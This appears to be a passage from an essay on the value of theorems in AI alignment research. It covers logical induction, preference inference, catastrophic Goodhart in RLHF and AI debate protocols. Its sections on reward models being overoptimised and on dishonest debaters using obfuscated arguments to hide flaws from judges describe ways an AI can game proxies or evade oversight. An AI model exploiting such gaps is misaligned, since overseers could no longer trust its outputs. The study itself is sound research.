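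The definition also separates two possible meanings of "probably true" in mathematics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only when the prover reached a statement, its prices would reflect the chance of a *proof*. If a statement can be neither proved nor refuted, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless. In logical induction, one share of each is worth a dollar together, because every labelling makes one of them true, so the two prices must add up to a dollar in the long run.

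Even a failed attempt to prove the main theorem could have led to another insight, that traders' orders should change continuously with the price. Prices and orders depend on each other. For example, a statement might amount to "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. If a trader switches from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the market cannot settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 places no order at some price in between. They credit this condition with letting logical inductors avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and suspect that other limited reasoners could use it too.

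It took the finished theorem to find out whether the definition describes anything. A definition can be clear and still describe nothing, as "the largest prime number" does. That was a real risk here, because Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, and some were already known to conflict. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable method can combine three of them, even with a very weak consistency requirement. Logical inductors lack one of those three, which is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more and more of the claim's instances hold.

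Logical inductors have 12 of the 17 desired properties. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain that they designed them for only two, being computable and being hard to exploit. The other ten, including good calibration and a form of trust in one's own future beliefs, follow from the definition, but nobody could have learned this without a proof. Researchers need to finish the proof if they want to know whether several requirements are compatible, though not if they only want more precise terms.

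### What logical induction left open

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their algorithm is extremely slow, and no program can calculate how long its prices will take to become good. In the pi example, the prices approach 10 cents, but the theorem doesn't establish when they will be close. There is also no obvious way to focus the algorithm on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

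Using a logical inductor inside an agent raises a further problem. An agent that runs a fixed program may have to consider what would happen if the program chose an action that it will not choose. Mathematically, this is a question about what follows from a false statement, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that a logical inductor would answer such questions sensibly.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would follow the path of Solomonoff induction. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. This doesn't answer Dewey's doubts about the practical use of logical induction, because the resemblance doesn't by itself show that anyone needed the ideal version to invent the practical methods. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggested a more direct test,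 which is to choose a limited subject and a collection of very simple traders, find approximate prices with standard methods, and see how well the result respects logical patterns.

Later theorists have built on the framework. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and uses it to study how to bet on claims that nobody will ever be able to settle. It is a good sign for deconfusion that other people can use the concept, but more theory does little to reassure someone who wants to see an effect on real systems. In 2018, Soares himself claimed only that logical inductors offered "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and that this could bear on how real AI systems might reason.

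### Why an exact concept may be further from the original

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. In 1950 he gave four criteria for doing it well: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The new concept should be usable in most cases where people used the old one, but he wrote that "close similarity is not required". In his example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with a technical one, which he called Piscis. The two did not even roughly coincide, but zoologists preferred Piscis because they could use it to state more general laws.

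Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a longer chain of such replacements in ancient Greece. It began with the debates in Plato's Academy, where speakers used analogies, examples and generalizations as well as strict deductions. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument included only arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises and sentences of forms such as "All A is B". Logicians gained exactness at each step but lost some of the arguments they had started with.

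Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that this loss is part of a deeper tension, which they call the *paradox of adequate formalization*. A formal concept has to resemble the informal one, or it is about something else. But it also has to differ enough to reveal something that people couldn't see with the informal concept. Carnap responded by giving up on a perfect match and valuing fruitfulness more. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think some tension remains even then, because without enough similarity the new concept no longer serves the purposes of the old one.

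Logical induction can be judged by Carnap's criteria if we treat it as a replacement for "probably" as mathematicians use the word.

| Criterion | How logical induction does |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Good for long series of similar claims, such as digits of pi. Poor for a single conjecture today, because most of the guarantees concern the long run. |
| Exactness | Complete, since every term has a mathematical definition. |
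| Fruitfulness | High by Carnap's measure for logical concepts, which is how many theorems they lead to. Its value for building safe AI is still uncertain. |
| Simplicity | One sentence states the criterion, although that sentence relies on several further definitions. |

The fruitfulness entry has two halves because Carnap said little about fruitfulness except that a fruitful concept is useful for making general statements. Dutilh Novaes and Reck want a fruitful concept to improve what people can find out and do. A definition could meet Carnap's standard but not theirs if it led to a hundred theorems without improving alignment researchers' bad plans.

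The paradox also gives us a reason to accept some gap between a definition and the original concept, since nobody would learn anything from a definition that matched everyone's intuitions in every case. But not every gap is useful. The off-switch game drew attention to the human's error rate, whereas we learn nothing about shutdown from the way it merges refusal with shutdown.

### Shimi's two traps

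Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, warns that people like him can rush from an untidy discussion to a mathematical definition and then study the definition instead of the concept. He admits he did this in his own work on what makes a system goal-directed, as John Wentworth pointed out to him. The mistake is tempting because formal work feels more like progress than arguing about words, and people become attached to definitions they have built.

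The other trap is to judge a definition by mathematical standards such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi thinks most deconfusion needs only basic tools, such as graphs and probability distributions. If an elegant definition leaves out an important detail, he counts that against it. He directs this advice at mathematicians, and encourages people from philosophy and the social sciences to try more formal models than they usually do.

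To avoid settling on a definition too early, Wentworth starts with one use of the concept, formalizes it for that use alone, and then carries the result over to others. He generally doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and he picks uses that are as different as possible. For "probably", the three might be claims about a digit of pi, a famous conjecture, and the output of the reasoner's own program. Logical induction handles the digit well and has theorems about the reasoner's own beliefs, but it is much less useful to someone who cares about a single famous conjecture.

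In a forum exchange with Shimi, another participant argued that anyone who is no longer confused about a concept should be able to formalize it with little more effort, and that being unable to do so is a warning sign. Shimi replied that alignment researchers already rely on valuable concepts that nobody has fully formalized, such as deception and the orthogonality thesis (the idea that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal). He thinks people always clear up confusion for some purpose, and that the purpose determines how exact they need to be.

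They ended up agreeing on most of it. Shimi accepted that a completely deconfused concept can be written as a mathematical model or a program, and the other participant accepted that people can make progress without one. The other participant still thought a premature-looking formal definition can be worth writing, to check whether its author understands the concept as well as they think. That seems right to me for definitions, but neither was defending a completed proof.

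### Signs that people have become less confused

One sign that a proof has reduced confusion is that people can now pose a question exactly, such as how much human error the off-switch robot should tolerate. Logical induction allows a similar question about limited reasoners. A theorist can restrict the traders to faster, simpler programs and ask which patterns the prices would no longer reflect.

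A proof should also let people reject a proposal without arguing about taste. Marcus Hutter and others proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and their method had many attractive properties. Sawin and Demski showed that no program can even approximate it, so it won't work for anyone who wants a method that a computer could follow.

Agreement is harder to fake among people who learned a concept separately. If two of them apply it to a case its inventor never considered and reach the same answer, the inventor has taught them more than vocabulary. Soares's story about infinity depends on this, since he could use Cantor's concepts without having Cantor's talent. An experimenter could test whether a formal definition of a word like "corrigible" has this effect by giving researchers descriptions of unfamiliar systems and comparing how often their verdicts agree before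 and after they read the definition.

The sign of deconfusion that best fits Soares's definition is that people stop making a particular error. For logical induction, the error would be to model a reasoner as knowing every consequence of its beliefs when the conclusion depends on its not knowing them. Garrabrant and colleagues expected their inductors to replace such models in game theory and economics, so one could check whether theorists in those fields have switched. The 1998 objections to AI risk are harder to interpret. If fewer people now say that intelligence is an incoherent concept, the reason may be clearer arguments, but it may also be years of watching AI systems become more capable. To credit the arguments, one would want evidence that the error disappeared first among people who had read them.

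## Theorems that show where the difficulty lies

It is easier to see what researchers work on after a proof than whether the proof made them less confused. A theorem is a *signpost* if it gives researchers a good reason to change what they do, even though it leaves the worry that motivated it unsettled. It may prove that a method people were counting on cannot work. It may show that the outcome depends on a quantity nobody had looked at, which researchers can then measure. Or one of its assumptions may fail in a way specific enough to give researchers their next problem.

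### A closed route: learning what people want by watching them

One way to give an AI good goals would be to let it watch people and work out what they want. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because it infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Most methods assumed that people choose optimally or make only random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a man renews his gym membership every year and never goes, a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he values paying for a membership he doesn't use.

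To do better, the AI has to infer both what he wants and how well he pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a person's behaviour is enough to determine both their wants and their *planner*, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all their biases.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee. She may like tea and choose well, like coffee but choose whichever drink she likes less, or have no preference and pick tea by reflex. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, even if the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, since one can always add a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. The proof is one line long, and they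 call it trivial. Hedging doesn't help much either, because by an earlier theorem of Tom Everitt and others, whatever an AI in this position does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not overcome this impossibility result, although it usually overcomes results of this type in machine learning. An AI therefore cannot rely on simplicity to rule out the explanation that a person who always picks tea loves coffee, however silly that seems.

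They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything this woman does is a million bits long, and that a few simple programming steps take 100 bits. Running her planner on her reward function reproduces her behaviour, so no explanation that contains both can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The table extends the three accounts of the tea to her whole life.

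| Account | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants whatever she does | 1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for any other | Take the action with the highest reward |
| She dislikes whatever she does | −1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for any other | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| She acts by reflex | 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and do what she does |

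Each of these explanations consists of her behaviour plus a few simple steps, so none needs more than 1,000,100 bits. All three are within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation, and none is useful for helping her.

A sensible account might be that she likes tea, wants to sleep well, and makes a mistake when she drinks strong tea at midnight. It has to specify where her mistakes are and how large. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her wants would need thousands of details like this. Her behaviour doesn't settle which of her choices are mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about such questions, and the same person answers them differently on different occasions. If the details take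 another 10,000 bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability (as in the usual version of the razor), the sensible account has almost no probability compared with the other three.

Those 10,000 bits are the weak point. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly accounts are short, at least in any programming language that can express the few simple steps briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible account is long, because a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would have more or less solved the problem already. They also prove, without relying on the conjecture, that one can reverse all the woman's preferences, have the planner reverse them back, and get an explanation of comparable length. But even a small difference in length could matter. If the double reversal added ten bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times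 less probable than the original.

In a forum exchange about the paper, one participant argued that simplicity may be enough after all, and that the paper's reasoning would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction would allow a "law" that replays the history and needs no starting conditions, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws. I think the conjecture depends on whether the shortest description already contains the parts of the sensible account. The shortest description of the universe's history presumably contains the real laws, so stating them separately adds little length. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour likewise contains her wants and biases, the sensible account is short too. Another participant would have been astonished to find that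 people have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. If they don't, the shortest program might describe neurons and contain no wants, and observers would be adding the division into wants and mistakes.

In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes the brain model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

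According to Armstrong and Mindermann, researchers have to supply *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because no amount of observation can provide them. One example is that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann take frequent agreement about who is being irrational as evidence that people already share many such assumptions. Assuming that mistakes are random slips is too strong and relying on simplicity alone is too weak, so they recommend looking between the two for the smallest set of assumptions from which an AI could learn the rest. That is a more definite research question than "how can an AI learn what we want?", and someone who accepts the theorem will not spend years collecting more behaviour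 to answer it.

### A quantity to measure: how fast large errors become rare

Chatbot developers mostly find out what people want by asking them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A *reward model* learns to predict people's judgements of answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, so the chatbot may end up giving answers that score highly but are bad.

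The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the new model's probability, the KL divergence, measured in *nats*, is the sum over all answers of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). It is zero if the models are identical, and it grows quickly if the new model often gives answers that the original almost never gave. Training maximises the average score minus *β* times the KL divergence, where the developers choose *β*. They hope that a model close to the original will give answers that the reward model scores accurately.

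*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope depends on the *tail* of the reward model's error, meaning how fast very large errors become rare. The score is *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/*t*² does, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as when the probability falls like *e*^(−*t*).

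Suppose training shifts 1% of a model's answers to ones with an error above 10,000 and otherwise leaves the answers' relative proportions unchanged. The average score rises by about 100 points or more. If the original model gave such answers with probability *q*, the KL divergence is at most 0.01 × ln(1/*q*). With a tail of 1/*t*², *q* is one in 100 million, so the KL divergence is at most 0.18 nats (the full formula gives 0.13). With an exponential tail, *q* is *e*^(−10,000), and the KL divergence is about 100 nats. If *β* is 10, the KL penalty for this 100-point gain is less than 2 points in the heavy-tailed case and about 1,000 points in the light-tailed case.

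The model can also shift fewer answers, but to more extreme errors. The average score still rises by about 100 points or more in every row of this table.

| Answers shifted | Errors above | KL divergence with a 1/*t*² tail | KL divergence with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | at most 0.18 | about 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | at most 0.003 | about 100 |
| 0.0001% | 100,000,000 | at most 0.00004 | about 100 |

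With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain stays the same, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty however large *β* is. Kwa and colleagues prove the general version, that for any target average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model meets both. If the true value is light-tailed, its average in such a model is about the same as before training. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

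They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, then the average true value rises without limit as the developers reduce *β*. Measuring how heavy-tailed the error is can therefore help a developer judge whether the penalty can work.

Kwa and colleagues took the measurement on two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on each model, plus 16,000 chatbot-written sequences on Starling. The small model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

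Sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so they also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found scored only about two points above the chatbot's average and was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. They could not rule out a heavy tail, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences of that length. They also measured only the total score, and inferred that the error is light-tailed because a light-tailed score with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

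This was good news about the failure Kwa and colleagues had described, but it did not explain an earlier result. In 2023, Leo Gao and others trained models against small reward models and found that, past some point, more optimisation made the answers worse. That should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails.

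They give an example in which the true value of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly right if they are more than one point from the average, but its error on the rest follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero for every kind of answer, and its tail is light. Yet almost all the very highest scores go to middling answers, because a middling answer with a large positive error is far more common than an answer good enough to deserve such a score. As selection for score gets stronger, the average true value of the selected answers goes to zero. The next step is therefore to measure how a reward model's errors vary with the quality of the answer, which is harder than measuring a tail because someone has to know the true quality.

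The theorem about heavy tails is an existence claim, and Kwa and colleagues say that what training finds depends on the training dynamics. They expect heavy tails to matter more for future sources of reward. For example, a stock-trading agent's natural reward is profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Its designers could cap the reward, as researchers do with scores in Atari games, but then the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

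### A next problem: the theorems on AI debate

Both reward models and inverse reinforcement learning depend on people being able to recognise a good result. An AI may produce something too complicated for people to judge, such as a very large piece of software. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems, each trained to win, argue about the answer in front of a human judge. The proposal relies on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

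Their theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm and the debaters with players who never make a mistake. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second half has only two, so he picks it. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12. She claims one in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12, and Bob picks 9 and 10. Now she has to say which of these is prime, and she says 9. The judge only needs to notice that 9 is 3 × 3.

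Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2^100 takes about 100 rounds, and the judge checks a single number at the end. If Alice's total is right, Bob has no winning reply. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps. A judge without debaters can check answers only in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

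Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate between two agents over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

#### What went wrong in trials with people

The theorem assumes that Bob has enough computing power to always tell which half contains the lie. This is easy for numbers up to 16, but for numbers up to 2^100, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him about 2^50 steps.

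By 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had tried debate with people in all the roles. Their *Debate update* describes how they changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. For instance, a debater could use a vague word and decide what it meant only after hearing the other side. They fixed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. But a dishonest debater could also often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and *Debate update* reports that they had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments*.

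The clearest example again involves primes. Let *x* be the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime without revealing a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Alice claims that *x* is prime. To defend this, she divides the numbers up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Both she and Bob know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he chose into ten more, and he guesses again. To catch her, he has to guess right about 300 times in a row.

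The failed assumption was that an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the error. Alice's strategy takes very little computation, but Bob would need an infeasible amount to compute his best reply.

#### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) replace the unlimited debaters with ones that have to work in a reasonable time. They prove that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge also needs to consult human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is.

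In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step and the judge checks it. The RSA-style trick with *x* no longer works, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

The 2018 protocol for simulating a process also worked only if the process was deterministic, as Irving and colleagues pointed out in a footnote. Human judgement is not deterministic, since two people may disagree about the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for judgements that vary. Their example is an AI that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out those with clear flaws. Alice might claim that a person would see a flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a number of people, and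 Alice wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

That number is fixed, but it can be very large. It depends on *K*, which limits how much the final answer can change when human judgements change slightly. With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 would require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Presumably nobody tried to make these constants small, and a real experiment would use far fewer judgements. Still, "a constant amount of human judgement" only describes how the number of judgements grows, and that number may be too large to collect in practice.

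The theorem requires an argument that Alice can write out in full. An AI may reach its answer through a short argument that only another AI could follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be too long for the AI ever to produce. Alice could instead expand only the part that Bob disputes, as in the prime-counting game, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments because it again breaks claims into smaller claims.

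#### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives a probability for each claim instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns points only if she gets the direction right, in proportion to his error. The debate continues with the claim she picked, and human judgement settles the last round.

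In the example with *x*, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges is 90% likely to contain no factor, and that exactly one of them does. His estimates imply that *x* is certainly not prime. If Alice knew which range held the factor, she could win points by challenging him there. But she doesn't know, and if she picks at random, her gains and losses average out to zero, so the ignorance that protected her in the old game now works against her.

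Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only modestly more computation and leaves her almost nothing to gain from lying. However, an honest Alice can also lose. Suppose *x* is prime, and Alice knows that all ten ranges are free of factors. Bob can give the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about *x*, but only ten percentage points off about any one range, so Alice gains little by correcting him.

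The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has *ρ* = 10, because the probabilities of error can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the claim that most studies support a drug as an example of a stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

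Stability also determines how long training takes. Under the old rules, with five rounds of ten claims each, Bob would catch a hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates if he guessed. Under the new rules, with *ρ* = 4, training gets a useful signal after very roughly 4^5 debates, or about a thousand.

If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses even if it is correct. This is the safer way for the method to fail, but it excludes many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language where a computer checks each step, and keep debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

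Another reason for caution is that Bob's computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a way to find it, because the procedure it uses only works if the right answers are already known. In a forum discussion of the result, one participant didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

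An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. A mistake of this kind would be hard to find in an informal proposal, because nobody could say exactly what its condition was.

#### Where the theorems meet experiments

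Most debate experiments since the trials with people have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which they see "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. Such studies don't test the 2025 theorem, which is about the results of training debaters under particular rules. In the forum discussion, one participant warned against aiming only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes and Christiano had asked whether debate gave the right answer with very high reliability, and that higher standard led them to take obfuscated arguments seriously.

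The 2025 paper recommends that in new experiments one debater, Alice, both break up the problem and choose what to pursue, while the other, Bob, only has to express reasonable uncertainty. It also recommends rewarding Alice in each round for predicting the direction of Bob's errors. An experimenter who adopts these rules would want to know how stable real arguments are, which nobody had a reason to ask before the theorem.

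Theoretical work has also continued. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) builds on the 2018, 2023 and 2025 results. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the goal of efficient checking with human judgement but uses a single AI instead of two. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how theorems and experiments together might support the claim that a system is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the outline still has many gaps, including systematic human error and debaters hiding information in the claims they choose.

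### Telling a signpost from a story

These results are easy to arrange into a line of progress after the fact, because every theorem has assumptions and somebody can always drop one, prove something new and cite the original. The off-switch game has about ten successors of this kind. A long list of successors may mean that a theorem identified an important difficulty, or only that its model was convenient to modify.

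Better evidence is that someone wrote down the next problem before anyone had solved it. The 2023 debate paper ends with the open question of whether honest debaters could have an efficient strategy for problems whose arguments are too long to write out, and the 2025 theorem partly answers it. Irving and colleagues also said in 2018 that their simulation protocol failed for processes involving chance, and the 2023 paper dealt with this. But Irving is an author of all three papers, and researchers often finish what they said they would do next. Stronger evidence is that Chen, Li and Xun, who had not worked on the earlier papers, were able to take up the stability condition and find that it was wrong.

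A theorem that points to a possible difficulty should also suggest measurements that could count against it. Kwa and colleagues described a dramatic failure, then measured whether current reward models were open to it. They reported that the models mostly were not, and turned to a different explanation for what Gao and others had seen. Had they found a heavy tail, developers would have had a reason to cap their rewards or stop relying on the penalty. The theorem had identified something worth measuring, because the two results would lead to different actions.

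The hardest thing to establish is whether people would have taken the same approach without the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Owain Evans and others were already building particular human biases into inverse reinforcement learning in 2015, which is one way to supply normative assumptions. So the general idea that behaviour needs interpreting was not new. The paper added an answer to people who hoped that a strong enough preference for simplicity would be enough to interpret behaviour, though even that answer depends partly on a conjecture.

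Obfuscated arguments are a similar case. A careful reader in 2018 could see that the theorem assumed unlimited debaters, and could have guessed that this would cause trouble. But people discovered the specific problem by trying to win dishonest debates, not by deriving it from the proof. The theorem mattered at that point mainly because it had stated exactly what an honest debater must be able to do, so Barnes and Christiano could tell that they had found a problem with the method and not just unskilled debaters.

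## What a proof costs and what it displaces

The first theorem on AI debate came seven years before the one about stable arguments, and the people who proved them could have spent some of that time on other research. The *opportunity cost* of a theorem is the value of the best other work the same people could have done instead. Critics of narrow results think the opportunity cost is high. They argue that few people can do alignment research well, that powerful AI may arrive soon, and that other work would reduce the risk more. If they are right, proving a theorem can be a poor use of a year even when the theorem is correct and clarifying.

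### Scarce people and short deadlines

What a theorem displaces depends on what its author would have done instead. A logician with a rare gift for proofs may be a mediocre experimenter, so six months of theory would displace six months of mediocre experiments. A good machine-learning engineer who turns to theory gives up much more. Theorists are also scarce. MIRI produced only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and Arb Research still found few people working on theory in its 2025 survey. That scarcity can be a reason to fund the work, because if the few people doing it stop, probably nobody will replace them.

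The person who started a 2026 forum thread, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, had the impression that most people now think theory is too slow if powerful AI is close, and that warning the public and politicians matters more. A deadline counts most against a theorem that becomes useful only after several others are proved. For example, a component of a complete theory of agency is worth little if nobody finishes the theory in time. Kwa and colleagues, on the other hand, published their theorem about heavy-tailed errors together with measurements of real reward models, so its usefulness didn't depend on later work. Some researchers think theory matters more when people will get only a few attempts, since they can't rely on trial and error.

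### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Funders have to judge, at least roughly, whether other work would reduce the risk more. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and found its research especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI regarded as among its best. According to Soares (2016), the twelve anonymous reviewers were four technical advisers to the funder, seven outside computer science professors and one outside graduate student.

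MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews of its papers were generally negative. The reviewers did not think two of the papers, "Inductive coherence" and "Asymptotic convergence in online learning with unbounded delays", contained important results. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), there was also a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem and partly because its research might improve.

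In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his own view of MIRI's research programme. He and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and had settled for a simple one: if people don't understand how an AI system should reason, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with a good deal of this, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory, which aims to describe reasoning completely from a set of axioms, would apply to the systems people build. He had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. He also expected that more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising.

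These doubts left him with a credence of roughly 20% that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, supposing that it reached a high level of maturity and that they did relatively little other alignment research. He was cautious about reading much into the research's lack of supporters. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers advocated it, so he knew that good work could go unappreciated because its style was unfamiliar.

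His credence fell to about 10% once he took other research into account. The alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Following Paul Christiano, he thought a system might need only a rough idea of what people want. Even a vague understanding is enough to rule out killing the user, and a system that understands that much will also tend to ask questions and avoid manipulating people, which should improve its understanding. If this approach succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little to add.

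Soares replied that some mistakes look small early in a design but are very hard to fix later. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice is still a major source of security flaws.

Dewey still saw a case for the work. He thought other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, and that MIRI was about the right size to find out whether it was more important than it looked, but he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher whom at least one of its advisers considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI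 was less likely to look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over the others. Logical induction came out of the same line of work as the two papers that the earlier reviewers had thought unimportant. If even expert reviewers can disagree this much about related results, a researcher has reason to be very uncertain about the value of her next theorem.

Dewey wrote that it would be very surprising if learning from people could not be usefully applied to early advanced systems, and reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become the field's most important method. He also thought that such systems probably wouldn't be understandable in MIRI's terms, and today's deep learning systems so far fit that expectation.

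One of Dewey's supporting arguments has held up less well. He reasoned that a system trained in this way could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano later encountered in their trials of debate suggest that approving each step offers less protection than he hoped. This somewhat weakens his reason for going from 20% to 10%. It adds little support for MIRI's programme, though, because trials with people exposed the problem.

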